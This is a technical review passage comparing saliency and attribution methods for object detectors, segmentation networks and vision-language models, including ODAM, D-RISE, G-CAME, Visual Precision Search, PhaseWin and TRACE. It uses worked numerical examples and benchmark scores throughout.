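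Since Y can be a class score or a box coordinate, ODAM can make five maps of one detection: one for the class and one for each side of the box. Taking the largest value at each cell combines them into a single map. D-RISE instead merges the class and box coordinates into one similarity score. In the examples that Zhao and Chan examined, the class maps concentrated on the middle of the object and the coordinate maps on its outer parts.

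FCOS, a one-stage detector, predicts the distance from a point to each side of the box, so the sign of a coordinate's gradient indicates whether a feature's contribution moves that side outwards (positive) or inwards (negative). Ten users ranked four ways of displaying this information, giving 200 rankings. They preferred the map of features that move the sides outwards, with an average rank of 2.06, and liked the map of features that move them inwards least, at 3.01.

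Separate maps for an object's class and the edges of its box can help trace an error. When the detector misplaced the right edge of surfboard boxes, the maps for that edge highlighted a person's leg and the horizon. In another photograph, the detector reported a motorcycle where a person was repairing a wheel, and the class map highlighted parts of two motorcycles parked nearby.

### Does the map pick out the right object?

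Zhao and Chan measure leakage between objects with the object discrimination index. If the energy of an area is the sum of the map's values there, the index is:

index = energy on other objects / energy on all objects

A map with 60 units on the target, 20 on other objects and 20 on the background has an index of 20/80, or 25%, because the background doesn't count. A lower index is better.

They compared methods on FCOS, using COCO and CrowdHuman, whose crowded scenes have an average of 22.6 people per image. For the user study, they showed 150 CrowdHuman maps per method to ten people, who drew a box around the person they thought the detector had found. Someone who did not know which method had produced each map then judged the boxes.

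| Measure | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index on COCO, using boxes | 77.0% | 71.0% | 34.8% |
| Index on COCO, using outlines | 72.7% | 66.3% | 19.5% |
| Index on CrowdHuman, using boxes | 91.4% | 95.3% | 56.9% |
| Users who identified the right person | 14.2% | 60.7% | 94.0% |
| Users' average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Insertion on COCO (higher is better) | 0.368 | 0.434 | 0.503 |
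| Deletion on COCO (lower is better) | 0.928 | 0.734 | 0.727 |

Much of ODAM's apparent leakage on COCO comes from overlapping boxes, since the index falls by nearly half when outlines replace them. On CrowdHuman, a uniform map would score about 96% if all the boxes were the same size and none overlapped. D-RISE scores about as badly, partly because it gives some value to every region. Users still did much better with D-RISE than with Grad-CAM, despite D-RISE's worse index. This may be because users can ignore faint values across the map and look for the brightest patch, but that explanation doesn't fit the finding that the brightest pixel of a D-RISE map fell inside the right box for only 1.5% of CrowdHuman detections. Zhao and Chan attribute D-RISE's trouble on CrowdHuman to the dataset's single class, which makes class similarity useless for telling people apart.

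Neither the index nor this user study measures faithfulness, since a plain drawing of the predicted box would do very well on both without explaining anything. Zhao, Hsiao and Chan (2024), in *Gradient-Based Instance-Specific Visual Explanations for Object Specification and Object Discrimination*, therefore separate the question of which regions were important for the prediction from the question of which object the detector found. ODAM's advantage over D-RISE is much smaller on the insertion and deletion scores, which relate to the first question. It is clearly ahead on insertion and almost level on deletion.

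People also found ODAM's maps more reasonable, though the study measured preference rather than faithfulness. Forty users ranked the maps from four methods for 120 detected objects and put ODAM first in 53.8% of cases and D-RISE first in 35.1%.

ODAM's largest practical advantage is speed. Zhao and Chan report about 2 milliseconds per map, compared with about three minutes per image for D-RISE with 5,000 masks. ODAM's time depends heavily on the detector and the layer. In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) measured 0.17 to 0.25 seconds per object for ODAM on five transformer detectors, with gradients computed back to the convolutional backbone. D-RISE took 18 to 56 seconds on the same detectors with 2,000 masks.

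### Reducing leakage between neighbours

ODAM's maps still leak when objects overlap. Xia and colleagues show this with two cows, and propose subtracting the maps of the other objects:

Δ_i = ReLU(H_i − max_(n≠i) H_n)

Here H_i is the combined ODAM map for object i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 but not blurred. If a cell has a value of 0.8 for one cow and 0.6 for the other, it gets 0.2 in the first cow's difference map and 0 in the second's.

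On FCOS, deleting the highest-ranked pixels of a difference map affected the other objects less than doing the same with an ODAM map. The deletion score for those objects, which should be high, rose from 0.961 with ODAM to 0.990. For the target, the deletion score was about the same and the insertion score fell slightly, from 0.461 to 0.443.

Unlike an ODAM map, a difference map removes evidence that two objects share. In a photograph of a person riding a horse, Faster R-CNN relied on the person's legs about equally to detect the person and the horse, so the legs nearly vanish from both difference maps.

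Zhao and Chan instead change the detector. Their training scheme, Odam-Train, makes ODAM maps during training and adds two penalties based on cosine similarity. For each true object, H_best is the map of the prediction whose box fits it best:

- Consistency, for another prediction of the same object: −log cos(H_best, H_same)
- Separation, for a prediction of a different object: −log(1 − cos(H_best, H_other))

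When two maps have a similarity of 0.9, the loss is only 0.11 if they belong to the same object, but 2.3 if they belong to different objects. Training with this loss produces a new detector, so its maps do not explain the original one.

The training reduced the index on CrowdHuman from 56.9% to 51.3% and barely changed FCOS's detection accuracy. On COCO, however, insertion worsened from 0.503 to 0.467 and deletion from 0.727 to 0.745. Zhao and Chan see a trade-off, because a map that separates objects sharply leaves out context. If a detector recognises a rider partly by the horse, a faithful map of the rider has to include some of the horse.

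The same maps can improve duplicate removal in crowds, where ordinary non-maximum suppression can delete correct boxes. Besides the overlap of two boxes, Odam-NMS checks the correlation between their maps. With the thresholds that Zhao and Chan chose, it makes these decisions:

| IoU with a stronger box | Correlation of the maps | Ordinary suppression | Odam-NMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | delete | keep, probably another person |
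| 0.6 | 0.6 | delete | delete |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | keep | delete, probably the same person |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | keep | keep |

With Odam-Train and Odam-NMS, FCOS found 75.1% of the heavily overlapped people in CrowdHuman, up from 61.6%. Faster R-CNN improved less, from 64.2% to 68.2%. The extra computation raised FCOS's total time per image from 0.114 to 0.178 seconds. Without Odam-Train, the same thresholds produced many more false detections.

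The correlations helped the program decide which boxes belonged to the same person, so the maps must contain some information that distinguishes one person from another. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the maps, but it doesn't show that each map marks the right features within a person.

### SSGrad-CAM: adding position to Grad-CAM

Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM (SSGrad-CAM), from 2022, keeps Grad-CAM's average weight for each channel and multiplies the result by a space map:

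S_k = |∂Y/∂A_k| / max |∂Y/∂A_k|

The space map is 1 where the gradient is largest and 0 where the detection doesn't depend on the channel. In the example, one dog gets 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 and the other gets 1.5 × 0 = 0.

The formula uses absolute values, so the space map drops the gradient's sign. In the earlier four-cell example, Grad-CAM gave the top left cell +0.8 although its true contribution was −0.8. SSGrad-CAM would give it +0.4, which is smaller but still has the wrong sign.

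Averaging over all cells gives a low weight to a feature that occupies only a few of them, so the map may highlight only part of the evidence. *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++* (SSGrad-CAM++; Yamauchi, 2024) addresses this by computing the channel weights as Grad-CAM++ does. It also uses a mask to limit the calculation to the area from which the detector extracted the object's features. In one photograph of a teddy bear, SSGrad-CAM highlighted a small area near the nose, while SSGrad-CAM++ also highlighted the eyes and ears.

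Yamauchi tested these methods on Faster R-CNN, and Xia and colleagues tested them on FCOS, both with COCO images. The table gives the scores for class probability or confidence.

| Method | Faster R-CNN: insertion, deletion | FCOS: insertion, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.650, 0.201 | 0.094, 0.949 |
| SSGrad-CAM | 0.916, 0.071 | 0.257, 0.649 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.942, 0.055 | 0.269, 0.608 |
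| ODAM | 0.745, 0.113 | 0.461, 0.613 |

SSGrad-CAM++ beat ODAM on both measures in Yamauchi's test, but ODAM had a much better insertion score in the test on FCOS. Each method did better in the test by its own developers; Zhao and Chan, who created ODAM, co-authored the FCOS comparison. The absolute scores are not comparable, partly because the FCOS test stopped after changing an area equal to that of the object's box. A user choosing between the two methods should run both on their own detector.

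Yamauchi's results also show that insertion is a poor measure of how well a map separates the target from other objects. Grad-CAM++, which highlights all objects of a class, had an insertion score of 0.853, well above ODAM's 0.745, but only 15% of its energy fell inside the target's box, compared with 74% for ODAM. Insertion measures only the target's score, so if the target is one of two dogs, restoring the other dog early barely lowers the result as long as the target is restored early too.

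### G-CAME: limiting the map to one place

G-CAME (Gaussian Class Activation Mapping Explainer), by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *G-CAME*, uses the gradient mainly to find the object, then darkens everything far from it:

1. Compute the gradient of the detection's class score with respect to the feature maps of a late layer.
2. Take the position of the gradient as the object's centre. In many one-stage detectors, the gradient at this layer is non-zero at only one cell. Faster R-CNN has several such cells, so G-CAME uses the one with the highest value.
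3. Weight each channel by its average gradient, as Grad-CAM does.
4. Multiply the weighted feature maps by a Gaussian mask that is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 around it, then add them up.

If the mask is 0.1 at the second dog, the first dog in the example gets 1.5 and the second gets 0.15. The width of the mask, σ, depends on the strength of the gradient and the ratio between the image size and the feature map size. A larger σ highlights a larger area.

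On COCO with a YOLOX detector, the brightest pixel of G-CAME's maps fell inside the correct box 98% of the time, compared with 86% for D-RISE. For objects that covered at most 0.5% of the image, 26.1% of the energy in G-CAME's maps was inside the box, compared with 0.9% for D-RISE. G-CAME took 0.435 seconds per object, and D-RISE took 252 seconds.

These localization scores are weak evidence of faithfulness, because G-CAME's mask forces the map to be bright near the object's centre. D-RISE had revealed that one detector used the tap above a sink, and G-CAME would dim such a tap however much it contributed to the detection. Unlike the localization tests, the pixel-removal test favoured D-RISE. Removing the 20% of pixels that D-RISE ranked highest lowered the detection's score by 42.3%, compared with 36.8% for G-CAME.

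### Segmentation: explaining part of a mask

To explain a segmented object, someone has to combine the scores of many pixels into one target. Seg-Grad-CAM, from 2020, adds up the scores of class c over a chosen set of pixels M:

Y = Σ_((i,j) in M) S_c(i,j)

M can be everything the model labelled "dog", the outline of one dog, or a single pixel. The method then applies Grad-CAM to this sum.

Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau point out in *Seg-XRes-CAM* that this cannot explain part of a segment, for the same reason that Grad-CAM cannot explain one detection. If M contains only the left dog's pixels, the gradients may be 1 at the left dog and 0 at the right, but averaging them still gives both dogs 1.5. Choosing a different M changes the channels' relative weights, but each weight still applies equally at every location in its channel.

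Their repair, Seg-XRes-CAM, averages the gradients over small windows instead of the whole grid. It can also take the largest gradient in each window. It then enlarges the result to the original grid and multiplies it by the activations. For a row of four cells with activations of 3 and gradients of 1, 0.6, 0 and 0, the maps are:

| Window | Weights | Map |
|---|---|---|
| One cell (HiResCAM) | 1, 0.6, 0, 0 | 3, 1.8, 0, 0 |
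| Two cells, average | 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 | 2.4, 2.4, 0, 0 |
| Two cells, maximum | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0, 0 |
| Whole row, average (Grad-CAM) | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 |

The evidence for Seg-XRes-CAM is mainly visual. Hasany and colleagues show maps for cars, birds, people and organs on CT scans, made with three segmentation networks. In these examples, Seg-XRes-CAM maps agreed with maps from RISE better than Seg-Grad-CAM maps did. RISE needed 2,000 runs on masked images for each explanation.

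Hasany and colleagues also blanked out everything outside the highlighted area and checked whether the model still segmented the chosen region. Taking the maximum in each window preserved the prediction better than taking the average, but it also kept more of the image, which makes the task easier. They acknowledge that their maps can be too fine to contain enough evidence for the prediction. The user also has to choose the layer, the window size and the pooling rule.

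### Transformer detectors

In DETR and similar detectors, each detection comes from an object query, a vector that the decoder updates at each layer. Cross-attention mixes information from the image tokens into the query, and the attention weights form a map for that object without any gradients.

EIVE, by Xiang and colleagues, builds its explanation from these weights. It picks the query with the highest product of class probability and IoU for the target, then combines that query's attention maps from the decoder's layers so that areas highlighted in every layer stand out. On COCO with Deformable DETR, a version of DETR in which each query reads only a few points of the image features, EIVE had an insertion score of 0.387, compared with 0.273 for ODAM and 0.270 for D-RISE. Their deletion scores were nearly equal, at 0.321, 0.332 and 0.320 respectively. EIVE needed 0.08 seconds per object.

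About 92% of the energy in EIVE's maps fell inside the object's box, compared with 30% for ODAM. A simple average of the same attention maps put only 75% inside, so some of EIVE's advantage comes from how it combines the layers.

Attention weights are also limited as explanations because they measure how much a query takes in from each token, and later steps may not use that information. Attention to a token on the dog can also bring in evidence from the background, because earlier layers have mixed the tokens. Zhao and Chan compared DETR's attention with ODAM maps and found that the attention covered too much and lacked detail. For a remote control on a bed, the encoder's attention covered more of the surroundings than ODAM's class map did. For a zebra, the decoder's attention marked all the animal's outer parts together, while ODAM showed which of them affected each side of the box.

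In 3D detection for driving, one query can draw on several cameras at once. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein, 2023) studies SpatialDETR, which predicts 3D boxes from six camera images. Its decoder layers attended to different parts of a pedestrian or vehicle, so a map from the last layer alone left out much of the evidence.

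The team tested this by masking the most highlighted pixels and measuring the detector's overall accuracy on the driving dataset nuScenes. Taking the maximum attention over all layers worked about as well as an adaptation of Grad-CAM that multiplies attention by its gradient, and both did better than using attention from the last layer alone. Because the test masked the highlighted pixels for all detected objects together, it could not show whether each map belonged to the right object.

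When an object appears in two overlapping camera views, the same weights give each camera's share of the attention. Beemelmanns and colleagues use this share to approximate how much each camera contributed. Switching off one camera and running the detector again would test this approximation directly.

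## Searching for a small set of regions that preserves the prediction

Search methods look for a set of regions that together are enough to preserve the prediction, which the methods covered so far don't check when they score each region. Search methods order the regions so that the first few recover most of the target score. They perform best in recent insertion and deletion comparisons for classifiers, detectors and captioning models, but they usually need hundreds or thousands of model runs per map.

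### Sufficiency and necessity

Let v(S) be the target score when only the regions in set S are visible, and let V be the set of all regions. Two quantities describe how well S explains the prediction:

sufficiency(S) = v(S)

necessity(S) = v(V) − v(V without S)

The sufficiency of a set of regions is the model's score when only those regions are visible. Their necessity is how much the score drops when they are removed and everything else stays. In the invented photograph of a dog on a lawn, the head has a sufficiency of 0.50 and a necessity of 0.62, which is its occlusion score.

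Trying every set would take too many runs, so most search methods are greedy. They start with an empty set and repeatedly add the region that raises the objective most, until every region is ranked. If the objective is sufficiency, greedy search picks the dog's head first and then the grass, because the head and grass together score 0.70, while the head and body score only 0.60. This order differs from the Shapley ranking, which puts the body above the grass.

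Both orders are correct, because the greedy order is meant for choosing which regions to keep and Shapley values are meant for dividing credit for the prediction among the regions. VX-CODE, a method for detectors, combines the two ideas.

Many search methods maximize the sum of sufficiency and necessity, which changes the result for the dog:

| Set | Sufficiency | Necessity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
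| Head | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Body | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Head and grass | 0.70 | 0.62 | 1.32 |
| Head and body | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.52 |

The search now picks the body second, because hiding the head and body leaves only grass, which scores zero. A greedy ranking is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its objective.

### Visual Precision Search for detection and grounding

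LIMA (2024) showed that greedy region search gets high insertion scores on image classifiers. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to two models that find objects described in text. One, Grounding DINO, is a detector that fuses image and text features. The other, Florence-2, works like a language model and writes out each object's category and coordinates. Both can also do visual grounding, which means finding the one object that a phrase describes.

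Visual Precision Search ranks the regions as follows:

1. Divide the image into 100 superpixels.
2. For each candidate set, run the model with only that set visible. Multiply each predicted box's IoU with the target box by its confidence in the target class, and keep the highest product. This is the sufficiency.
3. Run the model again with the set hidden, and subtract the highest product from 1. This equals the necessity plus a constant, which does not affect the ranking.
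4. Add the region that gives the highest sum, and repeat.

Ranking n regions requires n(n + 1)/2 comparisons with two runs each, so 100 regions take 10,100 runs.

The colours of the finished map show the order of the regions, but they do not directly show how much each region contributed. The first region gets the top score, and each later region gets its predecessor's score minus the size of its own gain. A region that adds a lot therefore falls further below its predecessor than one that adds almost nothing.

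Chen and colleagues tested the method on objects that Grounding DINO had found correctly. RefCOCO is a grounding dataset, and the LVIS images contain rare classes. Each cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score.

| Method | COCO detection | RefCOCO grounding | LVIS rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 0.310, 0.052 | 0.478, 0.272 | 0.201, 0.041 |
| D-RISE | 0.441, 0.040 | 0.618, 0.161 | 0.281, 0.029 |
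| Visual Precision Search | 0.546, 0.038 | 0.742, 0.125 | 0.370, 0.028 |

The gains over D-RISE are large for insertion but tiny for deletion, except on RefCOCO. ODAM does poorly. The team attributes this to the fusion of text and image features, which makes the gradients reflect both.

Florence-2 gives no confidence scores, so the search can use only IoU. The pattern reverses for this model, with deletion improving more than insertion. On COCO, the deletion score improved from 0.097 with D-RISE to 0.048, while the insertion score rose only from 0.748 to 0.776. The gains of 50.7% and 66.9% that the paper's abstract reports for Florence-2 are for deletion alone. Insertion rose by 3.8% on COCO and 6.1% on RefCOCO.

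The search can also be applied to a detector's errors, using the correct box and class as the target. Showing Grounding DINO only some of the top-ranked regions produced a correct detection for 69.7% of the COCO objects it had misclassified and 41.3% of those it had missed, compared with 50.3% and 26.9% when D-RISE ranked the regions. In the corrected cases, the image contained enough evidence for a correct detection, but something in the rest of the image interfered.

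### EAGLE: explaining the words of a caption

Vision-language models take in an image and a text prompt and write their answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies greedy search to these models in a method called EAGLE. The user chooses which tokens to explain, such as a whole caption or just the word "cat". The target score is the sum of those tokens' probabilities, with the prompt and all earlier tokens held fixed.

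On captions that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL wrote for COCO images, EAGLE had an insertion score of 0.701, while two gradient-based methods, LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++, both scored 0.560. EAGLE's deletion score was 0.460, compared with 0.546 for LLaVA-CAM and 0.507 for IGOS++. EAGLE was slower, taking 436 seconds per explanation, while LLaVA-CAM took 22 and IGOS++ took 63. But because it computes no gradients, it needed only 18 GB of memory, compared with 47 GB for LLaVA-CAM and 97 GB for IGOS++.

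Some words in a caption depend more on the preceding text than on the image. EAGLE estimates how much a token depends on the image by revealing the ranked regions one by one and adding up how far the token's probability is above its lowest value at each step. If the probability of "cat" goes from 0.2 to 0.8 to 0.9, the total is 0 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. If the probability of "of" stays at 0.95 throughout, the total is zero, so the image had no measurable influence on that word. This is more reliable than comparing the full image with a blank one, because a probability can rise and then fall as more of the image appears.

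### PhaseWin: fewer comparisons

Greedy search spends most of its runs on rescoring regions that were unpromising in the previous step. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, avoid much of this work by dividing the search into phases:

1. Measure the gain of every remaining region once, and accept the best one.
2. Sort the others by comparing their gains with the best gain. Strong regions go into a pool for immediate checking, weak ones wait for the next phase, and the weakest drop out.
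3. Take the top few regions in the pool, called the window, and measure their gains again now that the set has grown. Accept those that are still good, and refill the window from the pool.
4. When the gains in the window fall too far below the phase's reference gain, start a new phase.

Suppose the best gain is 0.40 and the two cut-offs are 50% and 5% of that gain. Regions with gains of at least 0.20 enter the pool, those with gains of 0.02 or below drop out, and the rest remain candidates.

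If the number of phases and the window size stay fixed, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of regions rather than to its square. The table shows the results in practice.

| Model and task | Regions | Greedy search: insertion, runs | PhaseWin: insertion, runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, COCO detection | 50 | 0.520, 2,549 | 0.479, 537 |
| Grounding DINO, COCO detection | 100 | 0.546, 10,100 | 0.514, 2,853 |
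| Grounding DINO, RefCOCO grounding | 50 | 0.728, 2,291 | 0.701, 630 |
| Florence-2, COCO detection | 50 | 0.768, 2,548 | 0.762, 2,184 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, COCO captions | 64 | 0.641, 4,169 | 0.635, 1,413 |

With 537 runs on COCO, PhaseWin had a better insertion score than D-RISE had with 5,000 (0.441). The savings on Florence-2 were small, however.

These results do not confirm linear growth. Doubling the number of regions on COCO multiplied PhaseWin's runs by 5.3, compared with a factor of four for greedy search. But the 100-region setting also used a window twice as wide and a different stopping threshold, so the results do not show how the number of runs grows at fixed settings.

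On ImageNet classifiers, PhaseWin kept about 93% of greedy search's insertion score on average, using a little over half as many runs. Most of the loss came from about 13% of the images, where a region's early gain did not predict its later gain well.

### Why the usual guarantee does not apply

Greedy search is guaranteed to find a set of regions that achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible objective value for a set of that size if the objective meets two conditions. Adding a region must never lower the objective, and the objective must be submodular, meaning that a region adds less when more regions are already present. The original paper on Visual Precision Search relied on this guarantee.

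Gu and colleagues prove that the sum of sufficiency and necessity cannot be submodular, except in a trivial case. In the dog photograph, adding the grass raises the sum by 0.32 if it is added first, 0.20 if second and 0.32 if last. A region's first and last gains always match, because both equal the effect of adding it to an empty set plus the effect of removing it from the full image. Submodularity requires that a region's gain never grow as other regions are added, so the gain would have to stay constant. This is the trivial case, in which the regions do not interact and sorting them once by gain is enough.

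The insertion curves differ between models too. In an example the team shows for both, gains mostly shrink for Grounding DINO but grow for Florence-2, where regions are more useful in combination. This may explain why PhaseWin saves so little on Florence-2, since a region's gain early in the search is a poor guide to its later value.

PhaseWin replaces submodularity with the assumption that regions belong to a limited number of meaningful blocks, such as object parts, and that the first region from a block brings most of that block's gain. Under this and further assumptions, it has a guarantee close to the classical one. The assumptions are plausible for many photographs but hard for a user to check. One is that the sum and the sufficiency rise and fall together. The guarantee can fail completely without it, and the paper constructs an example in which the sum is zero for every set although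 the sufficiency varies widely.

### CoPAIR and TRACE: looking for the set itself

Greedy search never reverses a choice, so it can miss the best set of a given size. Suppose a classifier scores a photograph of a bicycle at 0.40 when only the rider is visible, 0.30 for either wheel alone, 0.60 for the rider and one wheel, and 0.90 for both wheels. Greedy search picks the rider first and reaches 0.60 with two regions, although the two wheels would give 0.90.

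*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* proposes two remedies. CoPAIR merges about 64 superpixels into about 16 larger groups, scores each group alone, and then scores pairs of the best ones. It keeps the best pair unless a single group does nearly as well, and adds a third group if the score is still very low. It then ranks the superpixels within the chosen groups greedily, keeps just enough of them to reach 80% of the groups' score, and returns the rest to the pool. Greedy search or PhaseWin then ranks all the remaining superpixels.

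Large groups bring in superfluous regions, so CoPAIR is poorly suited to finding a compact set. TRACE, which appeared in July 2026, searches for exactly k superpixels:

1. Draw 32 random sets of k superpixels, with equal chances for all superpixels at first.
2. Run the model on each set and keep the seven sets with the highest sufficiency.
3. Raise the chances of superpixels that occur often in those seven sets and lower the chances of the others.
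4. Repeat for five rounds and return the best set seen.

With k = 10 and 64 superpixels, the update after the first round makes a superpixel that appears in six of the seven best sets about 87 times as likely to be drawn first as one that appears in none. The whole search takes about 160 runs, regardless of the number of superpixels.

TRACE can return its set as the explanation or use it to start a full ranking. Starting greedy search from TRACE's set raised the insertion score on the classifier CLIP ViT-L/14 from 0.843 to 0.868 and slightly reduced the total number of runs. On a ResNet-101, insertion rose only from 0.841 to 0.848, and deletion worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. CoPAIR was the better start on CLIP's convolutional version. In a smaller test on 100 images, starting from random sets gave slightly lower insertion scores than ordinary greedy search, so the gain comes from finding a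 good set.

The set that TRACE finds is usually one of several that would preserve the prediction. When TRACE searched for ten superpixels instead of eight, the top eight of the new set shared on average only 46% of their superpixels with the old set. A region outside the set may therefore be just as useful as one inside it.

### Correcting wrong answers with one mask

Vision-language models sometimes wrongly answer that an object is present. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* tests TRACE on errors from RePOPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contains a given object. For each error, TRACE searched for ten superpixels that made the correct answer most likely. The model then answered again with only those ten visible.

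| Method | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, errors corrected | LLaVA-1.5 7B, errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM, any number of top regions | 69.63% | 68.33% |
| IGOS++, any number of top regions | 72.59% | 70.33% |
| CoPAIR, one mask | 84.44% | 82.67% |
| TRACE, one mask | 94.44% (255 of 270) | 96.00% (288 of 300) |

Full greedy rankings corrected over 99% of the errors when any number of top regions could stay visible. However, they needed more than 4,000 runs per case, compared with about 165 for TRACE.

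The intervention shows that these wrong answers depend on which part of the photograph the model is given. With the same model and question, a suitable crop is usually enough to reverse the answer. The intervention also shows that TRACE is good at finding such a crop.

The experiment gives much weaker evidence about what caused each mistake. The mask hides about 54 of 64 superpixels, any of which could have been responsible. When the object is absent and the right answer is "no", hiding most of the picture may produce that answer simply because little is left to see. The experiment has no blank or random masks for comparison, so it cannot rule this out.

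The search also cannot correct a model in use, because it needs the right answer as its target. Given the wrong target, it might reverse a correct answer just as easily. The test protocol, taken from EAGLE, also includes objects that the model wrongly called absent, so the two rates do not measure false affirmations alone.

Hiding as little of the image as possible reveals more about the cause of an error. When LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported a snowboard, Chen and colleagues used this approach to trace the error to a surfboard in the picture. InternVL3.5 overlooked a spoon partly covered by a fork, but recognized it once they hid the head of the fork.

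### When the method optimizes its own test

Search methods optimize nearly the same quantity as the tests on which they lead. An insertion score averages the sufficiency of the first region, the first two, the first three and so on. A deletion score falls as the necessity of those same sets rises. When Chen and colleagues removed either half of the objective from Visual Precision Search, the result suffered mainly on the matching test:

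| Objective | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.537 | 0.080 |
| Necessity only | 0.363 | 0.038 |
| Both | 0.546 | 0.038 |

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* treats insertion and deletion as the practical definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, it is appropriate for a method to optimize these scores directly, and the overlap is not a flaw. This is a good argument if the goal is to find a few regions that preserve the prediction, because the set's score then measures success and anyone can check it with one run of the model.

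The argument is less convincing if the map is meant to show what the model used in the complete photograph. A search that tries thousands of masked images may find combinations that score well partly because of the masking. Gu and colleagues ran greedy search on photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 had misclassified, with the true class as the target. At the best point in each ranking, the visible regions gave the true class an average score of 0.74, compared with 0.45 for RISE rankings. A high score could mean that the regions contain real evidence that the rest of the picture outweighed, or that the masks created some of that evidence.

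On measures that the search does not optimize, its lead is much smaller. One is μ-fidelity, which checks how well the summed attributions of random groups of regions predict the drop in the score when those groups are hidden. These are Gu and colleagues' results for images that CLIP ViT-L/14 classified correctly:

| Method | Insertion | μ-fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.440 | 0.188 |
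| Integrated gradients | 0.421 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.151 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.172 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.174 |

Greedy search nearly doubles the insertion score of plain gradients but has a lower μ-fidelity. μ-fidelity may be unfair to search methods because it adds up attributions, and the attributions from search mainly encode an order. Even so, the result suggests that these maps should not be used to predict the effect of hiding an arbitrary part of the image.

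The pointing game is another test that the search does not optimize, though it measures agreement with annotations. For Grounding DINO on COCO, the top-ranked point fell inside the object's box for 98.9% of detections with Visual Precision Search and 95.0% with D-RISE. On RefCOCO, the figures were 94.6% and 94.0%. EAGLE had a larger advantage on single words in captions by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, scoring 77.9% compared with 67.3% for IGOS++.

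Hua Zhang co-authored the papers on Visual Precision Search, EAGLE, PhaseWin and TRACE, so results from other groups would be especially valuable. Testing with a planted cue, like the coloured dots that Petsiuk and colleagues used to test D-RISE, would be a more independent check because it would not use the insertion score.

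## Explaining how objects and their surroundings affect one another's detection

A good map for every detection may still not show how the detections depend on one another. A detector may find a bicycle partly because someone is riding it. The bicycle's map may then highlight the rider, but a single score per region cannot show whether the rider alone is evidence for a bicycle or is evidence only when the bicycle is also visible.

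### Measuring an interaction

The interaction of two regions is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not account for. If v is the target score with only the listed regions visible, then:

I(i, j) = v(i and j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(nothing)

Suppose a detector examines a photograph of a person on a bicycle and gives these invented scores:

| Visible pixels | Bicycle detection | Person detection |
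|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0.5 | 0 |
| Person | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.8 |

For the bicycle detection, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.3. Shapley values split this equally between the two objects, so the bicycle's pixels get 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 and the person's get 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. More than half of the person's value comes from the interaction, but the map shows only the total.

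Different kinds of dependence can produce identical maps. If a score is 1 only when two marks are both visible, each mark has a Shapley value of 0.5. If either mark is enough for a score of 1, each again gets 0.5. The interaction between the marks is +1 in the first case, where both are necessary, and −1 in the second, where they are redundant. On artificial datasets with logical rules, Schwenke and Atzmueller also found that scores for pairs of inputs had practical advantages for telling such relations apart.

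When an image has more than two regions, the interaction between any two depends on which others are visible. It is usually defined as the Shapley value of the pair, treated as one player, minus the Shapley value of each region when the other is absent.

### A table of effects

The rider helps the detector find the bicycle, but the bicycle makes the rider slightly harder to detect. For the rider's detection, the interaction is 0.8 − 0 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.1, and the Shapley values are −0.05 for the bicycle's pixels and 0.85 for the rider's.

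One way to explain the whole scene is to add the two detection scores and explain the total. The last column below shows the result.

| Pixels | Effect on bicycle detection | Effect on person detection | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | +0.65 | −0.05 | +0.60 |
| Person | +0.25 | +0.85 | +1.10 |

The sum does not show that the bicycle harms the person detection. A table with a row for each object and a column for each detection shows this harm, and also shows that the help is mostly in one direction.

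A simple version of this table takes few runs of the detector, because each run gives new scores for all the detections. For ten objects, hiding each in turn takes 11 runs, including one on the full image. Hiding every pair as well takes another 45 runs and gives the interaction between the two objects in each pair when everything else is visible. Exact Shapley values need all 1,024 combinations of hidden and visible objects.

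Pairwise interactions do not fully capture effects that depend on three or more objects. Suppose a detector gives a dining table a score of 0.6 when a plate, a fork and a glass are all visible, and zero otherwise. The interaction between the plate and the fork is 0 when the glass is hidden and 0.6 when it is visible. This difference of 0.6 is the three-way interaction. Ten objects form 120 triples, and the computation needed to test every triple grows quickly as scenes become busier.

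### Matching boxes after an object disappears

To fill in the table, a program has to match new boxes to old ones. If it uses D-RISE's best-match rule and hides one of two people standing close together, it may match the other person's box to both old boxes. The table then understates how much the hidden person's detection depended on that person's own pixels.

Matching old and new boxes one to one would prevent this, because the remaining box could be matched to only one person. Some cases would still be ambiguous, such as a new box that covers half of each person. The result also depends on whether the program scores raw proposals or final detections. Hiding one person can stop non-maximum suppression from removing a neighbour's box, and only the final detections show that effect.

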